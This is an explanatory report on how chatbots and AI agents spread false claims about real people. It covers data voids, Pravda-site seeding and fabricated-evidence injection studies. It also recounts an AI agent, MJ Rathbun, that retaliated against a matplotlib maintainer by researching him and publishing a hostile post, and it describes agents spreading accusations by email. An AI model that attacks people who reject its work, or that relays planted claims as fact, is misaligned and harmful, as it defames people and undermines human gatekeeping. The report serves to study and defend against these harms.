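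By November 2024, Bernklau was telling Australian radio that Copilot and ChatGPT had blocked his name completely (Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, 2024, *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*). If so, the block would have stopped the accusations but also kept people from finding his cultural journalism through those chatbots, which was what he had originally wanted to check.

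### An allegation reported as a ruling

A summary can also identify the right person but overstate what the sources say. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of selling unregistered crypto tokens and misleading investors. A federal court ruled against him on registration but declined to decide the fraud allegations without a trial because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations.

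In June 2026, Grybniak sued Google and X over AI answers about him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* quotes some of the alleged output, including an answer from X's chatbot, Grok, that he had committed securities fraud "according to" the SEC and a federal court ruling. The post's author thinks Grok was right about the SEC but wrong about the court ruling.

The difference is a few words. The SEC's press release describes the alleged deception in one paragraph and the court's ruling in the next, and a model that combined them in one sentence could easily attach the ruling to the wrong allegation.

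Errors like this may be especially hard to correct because most of the answer is true, the official sources are accurate and need no correction, and the press release does contain the word "fraudulent". Grybniak alleges that the answers continued after he told both companies about them. By the author's count, these were the eighth and ninth lawsuits of this kind in US courts.

### When few pages answer the question

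As far as the reports show, nobody had published a false page about Battle, MacIsaac, Bernklau or Grybniak. False pages matter most when a search finds little else. Researchers call such a gap a data void, meaning a topic that reliable sources have barely covered. If a chatbot reads five results and only four pages mention Jane Smith, it will read the false one every time. If 1,000 pages mentioned her and the chatbot picked five at random, it would read the false one in 0.5 percent of searches. (Search rankings aren't random, so this is only a rough illustration.)

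Well-known people can have data voids too. Many pages discuss MacIsaac's music, but a search for his criminal record might find only the other man's.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether data voids or deliberate seeding better explained why chatbots repeat false claims. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33 percent of answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding the web with false stories so that AI systems would pick them up. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard's questions were obscure and that its count included answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

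For their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on a single day in April 2025. Three questions concerned widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and the other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon-run weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. According to an appendix, they let each chatbot decide whether to search the web.

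Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site. The citations were unevenly spread:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers reasoned that if the seeding had worked, Pravda sites would have come up for all kinds of questions. But they came up only where reputable outlets had published little, which fits the data-void explanation better.

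The figures also give a rare measurement of how consistently a chatbot cites the same sources. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations and cited Pravda sites in 27 percent of its answers. If it had done so at random, two answers to the same question would have differed in whether they cited a Pravda site about 39 percent of the time. They differed only 3 to 4 percent of the time, because Copilot nearly always cited a Pravda site for some questions and almost never did for the rest. A chatbot would probably repeat an accusation from a single obscure page in the same way, close to 100 percent of the time for one question and close to zero for another. The test covered only one day, so it can't show how long this pattern lasts.

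The evidence is weaker for the false answers, since only 4 of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site, so its errors probably came from elsewhere, such as other pages or its weights. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were making things up, partly because several supported the same false claims. But chatbots that get a yes-or-no question wrong will always agree, because it has only one wrong answer.

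Seeding can also exploit data voids, because a planted page has the most influence when no other pages cover the subject. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and Lawfare describes false stories that spread across fringe sites until AI systems repeat them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but they doubt that the Pravda sites do, because those sites mostly translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

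This dispute makes little difference to what a search finds about a private person. Almost any question about the dentist is obscure, so a single page can determine the answer, whether its author was malicious or mistaken.

An answer can hurt the dentist even if it doesn't endorse the page. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim, about a third presented the claim as part of a set of "conflicting reports". That may be a small lapse in an answer about laboratories in Armenia, but the dentist could lose a job if a chatbot says "there are conflicting reports about whether she went to prison".

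### Links that a reader can check

Despite these errors, search often makes answers about people more accurate, as it did for GPT-5-Thinking's biographies. It also gives readers sources to check, which they don't have when a model invents a birthday. A reader could have discovered Bing's mistake about Battle with one click, and a careful reader of the SEC's press release would have learned that Grybniak settled without admitting the allegations.

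Many readers won't click through to the sources. In the Munich case, Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because the overview was a self-contained statement and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW.

People can also publish accurate pages of their own, but a denial has to mention the accusation, and a chatbot may repeat the accusation as fact. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely accused the American law professor Jonathan Turley of misconduct, and he wrote an article about it. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* reports that when the Washington Post put the same query to Bing, Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's article as proof.

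Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and both Copilot and Perplexity interpreted the SWR report about Bernklau correctly. Still, a page that states what the dentist has done is probably safer than one that lists what she hasn't, because a chatbot that retrieves only a snippet has no accusation to repeat. But such a page may not appear when someone searches for her name and "fraud".

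## Attack material published on purpose

With attack material, the false claim starts on a page that someone published on purpose. In contrast, nobody seems to have published a false page about Martin Bernklau before Copilot described him as a criminal.

An attack page has fixed wording and a web address. Unlike a confabulation, a blog post accusing the dentist of fraud is the same for every person and chatbot that opens it. Other people can link to it, quote it and save it. The dentist can also use the address to show the page to a lawyer, ask the host to remove it and check later whether it has gone. Arve Hjalmar Holmen couldn't do any of this with the probabilities that produced ChatGPT's murder story about him.

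An attacker also wants readers to believe the post, and true details help. It might give the dentist's real address, the year she opened her practice and the name of a former partner, then add a fraud that never happened. A reader who checks the first three claims will find them correct. If the dentist publishes a rebuttal, the attacker can use it to write a more convincing version.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

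Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and helps decide what code goes into it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers work, proposed a change that would make a small part of the library faster. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it act without a person approving each step. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running such agents on one's own computer.

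Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, so Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then looked up his record on GitHub, wrote a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and published it on its own website on 11 February. It also linked to the post in a comment under the closed proposal, where the other maintainers would see it. In the comment, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib.

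The agent published a log of its actions as a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). According to the log, the agent found at least seven earlier changes by Shambaugh that had made matplotlib faster. The project had accepted one with a 25 percent speedup, but Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposal for a 36 percent speedup. The agent used this contrast to call him a hypocrite. In the log, it described the attack post as "a permanent public record" and listed monitoring his response as a next step.

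Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this". He had already removed his details from data brokers and was careful about what he posted under his own name, so there may have been less to find than for most people.

### False statements and hostile opinion

Much of the attack was true. Shambaugh had closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent, and he had made similar improvements himself. The post misled readers mainly through what it left out and the motives it attributed to him.

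The post's clearest factual error is its claim that Shambaugh "decided" AI agents weren't welcome. He was applying matplotlib's policy, which Manita and Amari (2026) describe in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* as a standing ban on contributions from autonomous agents. Anyone can check this against the project's published rules.

The charge of hypocrisy also depends on leaving out context. Shambaugh had found this speedup himself, measured it and written it up as an exercise for new programmers. This took him longer than making the change would have, but he wanted a person to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

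The most hostile passages are about Shambaugh's state of mind. The post called him insecure, said the agent's work had threatened him and accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom". No document could prove or disprove that he felt threatened. He also says the post presented invented details as fact, although he doesn't list them.

He could ask a website to correct the false statement about who made the rule. Challenging the word "insecure" would be harder because it is an opinion, and American defamation law generally protects opinions that don't imply false facts.

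Opinion also makes it harder to tell when a chatbot has repeated a false claim. The sentence "An AI agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice" will always be true, but an employer who looks him up will still see his name next to the word "prejudice". If the chatbot reports the prejudice as fact, without attributing the claim to the agent, it is making an unsupported accusation. Grok allegedly made a similar mistake when it presented an allegation about Sergii Grybniak as a court's finding.

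Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's site instead of his own account or the full discussion on GitHub. His estimate wasn't based on a survey, but it makes sense that readers who saw only the attack were more likely to believe it. A chatbot that retrieves only the attack page also lacks the information in his account and the GitHub discussion.

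### What the operator did

About a week after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In an account that Shambaugh quotes, the operator said the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told it to create a website, blog often and manage its own schedule of GitHub tasks. Most of the operator's messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with some version of "you respond, dont ask me".

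The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack.

The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

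Outsiders can't verify this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an agent. Part of his evidence is the timing. The agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for someone working by hand.

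The timing is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence of whether the operator had told it to retaliate. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that it is trivial to prompt one to do it. Outsiders can see only the GitHub activity logs, which don't include the operator's messages.

### The apology and the copies

The agent apologised in the GitHub discussion and in a new post. The operator also apologised, but conditionally, in a statement that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you" (quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*).

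Accounts differ on whether the agent's attack post was removed. NDTV reported that it was later taken down. Shambaugh, writing after the operator came forward, said it was still up after the apology, which he took as a sign that nobody was supervising the agent. His account is more convincing for that period because he was following the site closely. *Two Hours of War* is still on the agent's site and still gives the attack post's address, but that doesn't prove the post is still there.

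Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that there would be a public record of what had happened. The account then became inactive. A reader of his blog had advised him to link to archived copies in case the agent's owner deleted the originals.

Removing the attack now wouldn't remove its words from the web, because Shambaugh's first post quotes long passages from it, and Manita and Amari repeat the accusation about the fiefdom. These copies are much less harmful than the original because they explain who wrote it and why, so a chatbot that uses one of them can answer correctly.

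For a while, chatbots may have been able to open the attack but not Shambaugh's reply. His blog blocked AI systems from collecting its pages, and he couldn't work out how to turn the block off when he tried. There was no reason for the agent's site to block them. News coverage and a copy of one of his posts in the AI Incident Database gave chatbots other ways to find his account, although one news article attributed invented quotations to him.

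No one has published a count of how often chatbots repeat the agent's accusations. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He thinks the counter-narrative he started that same day has worked "for now". He recognised the author as an AI agent, understood how such agents work and had several free hours to write. The dentist might not learn about an attack on her until a patient mentioned it.

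### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one page could change what chatbots said about a person. He published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he cited an imaginary South Dakota championship and filled out the ranking with invented people and real journalists who had given him permission. He wrote the article in 20 minutes. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact, but Claude was not.

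Germain had chosen a data void, a subject with no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line. An accusation against a private person would often have no competing pages either.

The test shows that a planted claim can reach several companies' products in a day. Claude answered differently, so a target who checks only one chatbot could miss the problem. The test doesn't give a recurrence rate. It also used a boast about eating hot dogs, and a provider might make its chatbot more careful with accusations of crimes such as fraud.

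### Fabricated evidence

Germain's page included a made-up championship as evidence. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such evidence sways a model that is given it. The researchers started with 729 misleading statements, including stereotypes and falsehoods about brands, medicine and politics. A smaller model rewrote each one as objective-sounding text with fabricated support, such as statistics and case studies. The researchers then gave the model they were testing this text, a related question, and instructions to use the text if it was relevant.

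GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (contradicts the statement) to 10 (fully supports it). Human raters agreed closely with its scores on a sample of 30 answers. The table shows the average scores for direct questions about political falsehoods, with the more effective of the two rewriting models.

| Model tested | Without the fabricated evidence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4 | 9.0 |
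| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 | 9.4 |

Newer models did only somewhat better. GPT-5.4, which had a separate safety filter, still scored 8 or more on 27 of 33 statements. Nearly all of its resistance came from the filter blocking the text before the model could answer, and the model endorsed the claim when the text got through.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary web page can do. The researchers put the text directly into the model's input, so no search engine had to find it, and they included instructions for using it. When they supplied the same text as plain background, the effect was weaker because the models quoted it instead of presenting it as their own view.

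A comparison with two earlier methods, which plant false documents for a model to retrieve, shows the same difference. The researchers checked 20 answers for each method. The models attributed the claim to an outside source in 70 and 55 percent of answers with the earlier methods, and in 5 percent with the new one. A chatbot that finds an attack on the dentist may be more likely to write "according to one website" than to state the accusation as fact. That is better for her, but an employer may not care much about the difference.

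The wording of the planted text also mattered a good deal. On political falsehoods, one of the earlier methods raised the average score only to 3.1, while the new method reached 8.0 even with the weaker of its two rewriting models. On brands, where the models were less resistant, the scores were closer, at 8.2 and 9.0. A plain insult about the dentist might have less effect on a chatbot than a calm account with a case number and a quotation from an invented official.

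Providers can catch some manipulated answers after the model generates them. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, flagged 93 percent of a sample of manipulated GPT-4o answers as unsafe. A smaller open model, given a policy written for this attack, flagged 80.5 percent of manipulated answers and only 1.4 percent of normal ones. But these checkers were looking for generally harmful or misleading views, and they can't detect that an ordinary-looking sentence such as "The dentist was convicted of fraud in 2019" is false.

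### An accusation sent by email

An agent can also spread an accusation without publishing a web page. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave AI agents email accounts and lasting memory, then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In one case study, an agent passed an accusation on to its contacts.

A message like this is harder to remove than a blog post, because every recipient has a separate copy and no host can delete them all. It may look more trustworthy than a page on an unknown website, since it comes from a contact. Search engines can't find it, so chatbots won't normally repeat it to strangers. They could if a recipient posts it online, or if a recipient is another agent that saves it and uses it later. A correction would have to go to everyone who received the original, and the sender's mailbox may be the only record of who they were.

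The case is a demonstration under test conditions and doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. An agent with an address book can already reach people who know the person it writes about, whereas MJ Rathbun needed a website and a reason for strangers to visit it.

### Copies after a quick removal

A Romanian case shows how little a fast takedown can achieve once other sites have copied the text. In August 2018, an unknown person posted an advertisement on a classified-ads site run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number without her consent. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, crediting the original site, and those copies stayed online.

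In *X v Russmedia Digital*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it shared responsibility for why and how the data were processed. The company couldn't avoid its data-protection duties by relying on the EU rules that shield hosting services from liability for what their users post.

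The court required marketplaces like Russmedia's to meet most of these duties before publication. They must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, a legal category that includes information about someone's sex life, and then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, they must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies. False information about someone's sex life also counts as sensitive, so the woman was protected even though the advertisement was untrue.

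Russmedia must also take security measures to make it harder for other sites to copy such advertisements and publish them unlawfully. These measures can block some automated copying, but they can't stop someone from taking a screenshot. The judgment doesn't give Russmedia the power to delete pages from other companies' sites, so the woman still has to deal with each site that already has a copy or ask search engines to delist the pages.

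Each additional copy makes complete removal less likely. Suppose an attack on the dentist appears on five websites, and each removal request has an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others. She has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five removed. One surviving copy may be enough for a chatbot to keep repeating the accusation.

The judgment would help her less than it would have helped the woman in Romania. An accusation that she overcharges patients isn't sensitive data in this sense, so the duty to check before publishing wouldn't apply. How far the reasoning extends to a service such as GitHub, where users publish their own websites, is also unsettled, because the court relied partly on Russmedia publishing advertisements for its own commercial purposes.

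### Who can take the text down

An agent has no legal standing, so a court can't order it to delete a post or pay damages. Manita and Amari found that most of the six open-source organisations they studied hadn't planned for this. Four assigned responsibility to "the contributor" without addressing what happens when no human contributor exists. SymPy, a mathematics library that received a proposal from the same agent, had this gap in its policy, and a proposed amendment to close it had not won approval by May 2026.

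Someone still set up the agent and gave it access to a website, but it is hard to find that person and establish what they are responsible for.

| How the text came to be published | Who can delete the original | Whom a court could most plausibly order to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote and posted it | The author or the host | The author | The author may be anonymous, refuse or post it again |
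| An agent posted it on instructions | The operator, the agent or the host | The operator, who chose the target | Someone has to identify the operator and prove the instruction |
| An agent posted it without specific instructions | The operator, the agent or the host | The operator, on the ground of careless supervision | The operator may not know about the post, and the law on responsibility is unsettled |

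Shambaugh considers it impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent is running on. That is probably too strong, since GitHub keeps account records and a court could order it to disclose them. But getting a court order takes time and money, and MJ Rathbun's operator had rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An operator who runs an open model on a home computer doesn't need a model provider.

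In all three cases, the host can delete the page without knowing who wrote it or whether anyone gave the order. How agents act therefore matters more for deciding who is to blame than for getting the page removed. Whether the host must remove it depends on the country. In the United States, the legal protection for websites that carry other people's content may let a host keep the page up, while a European host that ignores a valid complaint takes a greater legal risk.

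A model provider can close the operator's account, which may stop the next post but doesn't remove the existing one. Matplotlib's policy allows the project to ban an agent and report it to GitHub, but neither step removes anything from the agent's own website.

An agent that keeps running can also undo a takedown. MJ Rathbun could write, publish and link to a post without asking anyone, and in its log it treated rejection as a reason to "fight back". If the host removes a page while an agent like that is still active, the agent may respond by publishing a new version elsewhere. The target would do better to save the evidence, get the agent stopped if its operator can be reached, and then ask the host to remove the page.

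## How generated falsehoods return to the web and to later models

A false claim can also reach the web without anyone meaning harm. Someone asks a chatbot about the dentist, believes the answer, and copies it into a news article, business profile or forum post. A search service indexes the page, and other chatbots retrieve and cite it. A developer may later include the page in the training data for a new model. The first chatbot might never have repeated the claim, but the published copy has fixed wording and a web address, just as an attack page does.

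Publishing false chatbot answers on the web can add many exposures even if people rarely do it. In the earlier example, an invented claim produced 6 exposures and a web page produced 720. Suppose each of the 6 people who see the invented claim has a 1 percent chance of putting it on a similar page. The chance that at least one does is about 6 percent, which adds about 42 expected exposures (0.0585 × 720), seven times as many as the chatbot produced directly.

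In 2023, Jonathan Turley wrote an article about a false accusation ChatGPT had made against him, and Bing then cited the article as proof of the accusation. These were the first few steps by which a generated falsehood can return to the web and to later models.

### Invented quotations in Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh. The article attributed several quotations to his blog, but he hadn't written any of them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the two Ars Technica authors, said he was ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of Shambaugh's words.

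Shambaugh suspects that ChatGPT couldn't open his blog and made up plausible quotations instead, much as it made up a lawsuit in the Walters case.

The false quotations expressed sensible worries about AI agents, so most readers would have had no reason to doubt them. Shambaugh discovered them because he read the article and knew what he had written.

Ars Technica took the article down later the same day, Friday, according to 404 Media. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, but that seems to be when Ars Technica published its retraction. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

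The article spread even though it was online for only a few hours. Creative Collaboration's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (2026) reproduces part of it, including three passages of invented quotation, with no retraction notice. A search index stored this copy on 7 March, almost three weeks after the retraction, and again on 4 May. The copy's text doesn't mention Ars Technica, so someone who found it through a search would have no obvious reason to look for a correction.

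Some copies are less misleading. Shambaugh links to an archived version of the withdrawn article and repeats one of the quotations, clearly labelled as false. Weber, in *Retraction*, also reposted the retraction on a Swiss finance site under the original headline. A chatbot asked for Shambaugh's views on AI agents could therefore answer correctly or incorrectly, depending on which page it retrieved. Neither Shambaugh nor the news reports describe a chatbot repeating the invented quotations.

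A different false version appeared the day after the Ars article. Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026) said the blog's author had been attacked by his own AI assistant, named Sham, which would make Shambaugh the agent's owner. The story could have come from another chatbot that couldn't open his blog, but that is a guess.

Search engines can also index posts quickly. Shambaugh told WTOP in *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) that the attack post was on the first page of Google results for his name a day later.

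### An encyclopedia written by a chatbot

Some generated text goes onto the web without a person copying it there. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, is written by the company's chatbot, Grok.

In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, New York Times reporter Savage (2026) describes his own Grokipedia entry. He found the basic facts of his biography accurate, but the entry also described nonexistent articles in which conservative publications criticised his reporting. It also reversed one of the real disputes, in which Savage had criticised a National Review writer, who conceded the main point. The entry described the National Review as criticising Savage, with a footnote linking to the writer's concession.

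Savage thinks, based on a single entry, that Grok invents such disputes because its instructions require conservative criticism. The accurate parts of the entry make the false ones more believable. Such accurate passages are probably typical of the site, since most of Grokipedia copies or lightly paraphrases Wikipedia, according to an analysis DiResta cites in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

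Other companies' chatbots use Grokipedia as a source. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content has appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Claude. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* adds Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The marketing company Ahrefs found more than 263,000 references to Grokipedia in its tests, although the site was a minor source overall. These reports show that chatbots retrieve and cite generated pages, but not that any chatbot has repeated the invented articles about Savage.

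Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly. They propose changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. Lawfare notes that Grok once processed some proposals within minutes. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24, leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports that reviews then stopped, but that the site still received an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026. During such a freeze, a false claim can stay on the site even if a newer version of Grok would no longer write it.

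The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler call the rumours that AI systems spread about people "feral" gossip and expect it to become more common, according to the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*. Their prediction comes from philosophical analysis, but Grokipedia shows one way it could happen, since one company's chatbot writes the page and another company's chatbot repeats it.

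### Articles written from earlier generated articles

A model can also use a generated article as material for a new one. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, October 2026) tested what this does to false claims, using twelve facts, each paired with a false version that changed one detail. For example, NASA held a 2015 briefing about Mars in Washington, and the false version moved it to Houston.

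Four models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, wrote short articles for a general audience. For each fact, a model wrote two articles in each of five rounds, working from twelve texts each time. Six of the texts gave the false version, two gave the correct one and two provided background.

From the third round on, the last two texts differed between the groups. In the recirculation group, they were the two articles the model had written in the previous round. In the comparison group, they were outside texts padded to the same length, three-quarters of which gave the false version. Both groups therefore kept receiving the false claim from outside, and the experiment measured the effect of adding the model's own earlier articles.

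One of the four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, then checked whether each article, including those it had written, contained the complete false claim and, separately, whether the article endorsed or rejected it. The table shows its counts for the final round.

| Articles, out of 96 in each group | With outside texts | With earlier generated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
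| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |
| Endorsed the correct version | 25 | 22 |

The complete false claim appeared 7.3 percentage points more often, while endorsement of it fell by 8.3 points. Liu attributes this to the models turning assertions into reports of what other people believed. One generated article on the NASA briefing said, "Most community posts place the event in Houston", and gave Washington as the alternative. The article didn't endorse Houston, but the next writer still received the claim that most people placed the event there. On this fact, the number of articles endorsing Houston fell from two of eight to none, while the number that mentioned it without rejecting it rose from six to all eight.

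The evidence is stronger for the increase in false claims than for the fall in endorsement. The 95 percent interval for the increase is 2.1 to 13.5 points, so the increase is probably real for facts like these. The interval for endorsement runs from a fall of 22.9 points to a rise of 6.3, so the fall could be due to chance. Almost all of the increase came from one model, Kimi, which went from 17 articles with the false claim to 23. The other three models together went from 68 to 69, and had little room to rise because nearly all of their articles already contained the claim.

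In a second experiment, Liu removed the false detail from earlier generated articles to see if later ones would stop repeating it. "Place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", and the rest of the article stayed the same. Across the twelve facts, this made almost no difference. In the first run, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the detail was left in, and 36 did when it was removed. In the second run, 36 did in either case.

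The outside texts still mentioned Houston, so the models could take it from there. The test was also weak, because fewer than half of the earlier articles qualified for an edit and the rest stayed the same. The edit did affect one false quotation, which came from a separate set of facts that Liu used for development. One model repeated it in both of its articles when the wording was left in and in neither when it was removed, and a second run gave the same result. But another model's results were inconsistent, so this is only weak evidence that exact wording may be easier to get rid of.

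For the dentist, the results suggest that correcting one AI-written article won't do much while other pages still carry the accusation. Even a cautious article can help spread it, because a later model can pick up the accusation from a sentence like "Some websites say she was convicted of fraud."

The experiment doesn't show what would happen to a false claim that appeared on only one page. Half of the texts in every round repeated the false version, whereas a claim that a model made up once may appear nowhere else and might disappear as later writers leave it out. Liu also gave the articles directly to the models, so the experiment doesn't test whether a search engine would have found them or whether training on them would have changed a model's weights.

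### Invented experts who outlast the model version

*The Ghost Couple* provides evidence from the real web about invented experts. Brzozowski and Chung asked nine versions of Claude 30 times for one fictional expert and 30 times for a pair. The table lists the versions in order of release.

| Claude version | Single-expert answers naming Elena Vasquez | Pair answers naming both Vasquez and Marcus Chen |
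|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

The pair nearly disappeared, but Vasquez on its own declined much less evenly. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the names. A change in training unrelated to names could also explain their figures, and with 30 requests, one answer changes a figure by about 3 percentage points. Whatever the cause, the name a model invents most often can become rare within a year.

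The names were spreading on the web. In March 2026, searches for the Claude pair returned 515 pages, 460 of which had both names in the title or description. One site listed them as faculty members. Another presented Vasquez as clinic staff and used a stock photograph as her portrait. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes that predated chatbots had added a "team" page that credited Chen with visits to eleven eruptions.

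On ResearchGate, pages combining surnames typical of the models' invented experts began to surge in December 2025 and reached 62 a month in April 2026. Pages with a comparison set of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month. Newer versions of Claude had mostly stopped producing the surname pair by then. Surnames typical of Claude, Gemini and GPT models all surged at the same time, so Brzozowski and Chung attribute the timing to a wave of fake-paper production rather than the release of any one model.

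The invented experts have also entered Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Brzozowski and Chung searched it by journal title and found 1,655 records that named two nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though they hadn't searched by author name. Each record has a DOI, a permanent identifier that academic databases use to find publications. Semantic Scholar, one such database, hadn't indexed any of these records by May 2026.

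Most of the records are dated 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo registered nearly all of them in March and April 2026. False dates could make them harder to keep out of training data. A developer who used only older documents to avoid AI-written text would include these records if the filter relied on the stated year.

The study shows that generated text can outlast a model's tendency to produce it, but not how often this happens with false claims about real people. Vasquez, an invented expert, appears in answers to a very common kind of request, so thousands of people could independently publish text that names her. A false claim like the accusation against Mark Walters may appear in only one answer, and it would reach the web only if someone published that answer. A real person can also object to the claim.

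Brzozowski and Chung point out that there are real people named Elena Vasquez. A chatbot that looks one of them up may now find papers she never wrote and a clinic where she never worked.

### From web pages into a later model's weights

The last step is the hardest to observe, because companies rarely publish their training data. There is good evidence that one model's inventions can enter another through training. Brzozowski and Chung describe earlier work in which researchers examined models trained further on text written by Claude. The researchers recovered an invented "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" from training material on five unrelated subjects. Before Vasquez, Rodriguez was the name Claude used most often for invented experts.

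In that case, developers had deliberately trained on Claude's text. A false page about the dentist would first have to get into a general collection of web pages and survive filtering, and even then one page might not be enough. Vasquez's decline also suggests that publication doesn't guarantee a return. Newer versions of Claude mention her less, although the web contains more pages about her. (Much of that text may have appeared too late for their training data, so this evidence is weak.)

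Researchers could use the invented quotations from Ars Technica to test whether newer models learn generated falsehoods from the web. With web search off, they could give a newer model the first half of a quotation and check whether it completes the rest word for word. A match alone wouldn't prove that the model had learned the quotation from the web, because ChatGPT generated the words and a related model might generate them again. The researchers would also need to test models trained before 13 February 2026 in the same way. If only the newer models completed the quotation, they probably learned it from the published copies.

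### Corrected claims in human memory

Even after every page has been corrected, a false claim can still affect the reasoning of people who have learned that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Liu cites this research as a reason to study how readers respond to generated articles, but the experiment didn't test readers.

An employer who read that the dentist had been convicted of fraud might still feel uneasy about hiring her after accepting the correction. The employer may also never see the correction. A newspaper can add a notice to an article, but someone who closed a chatbot conversation months ago may not learn that the answer was wrong.

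## What providers do when a person asks for a correction

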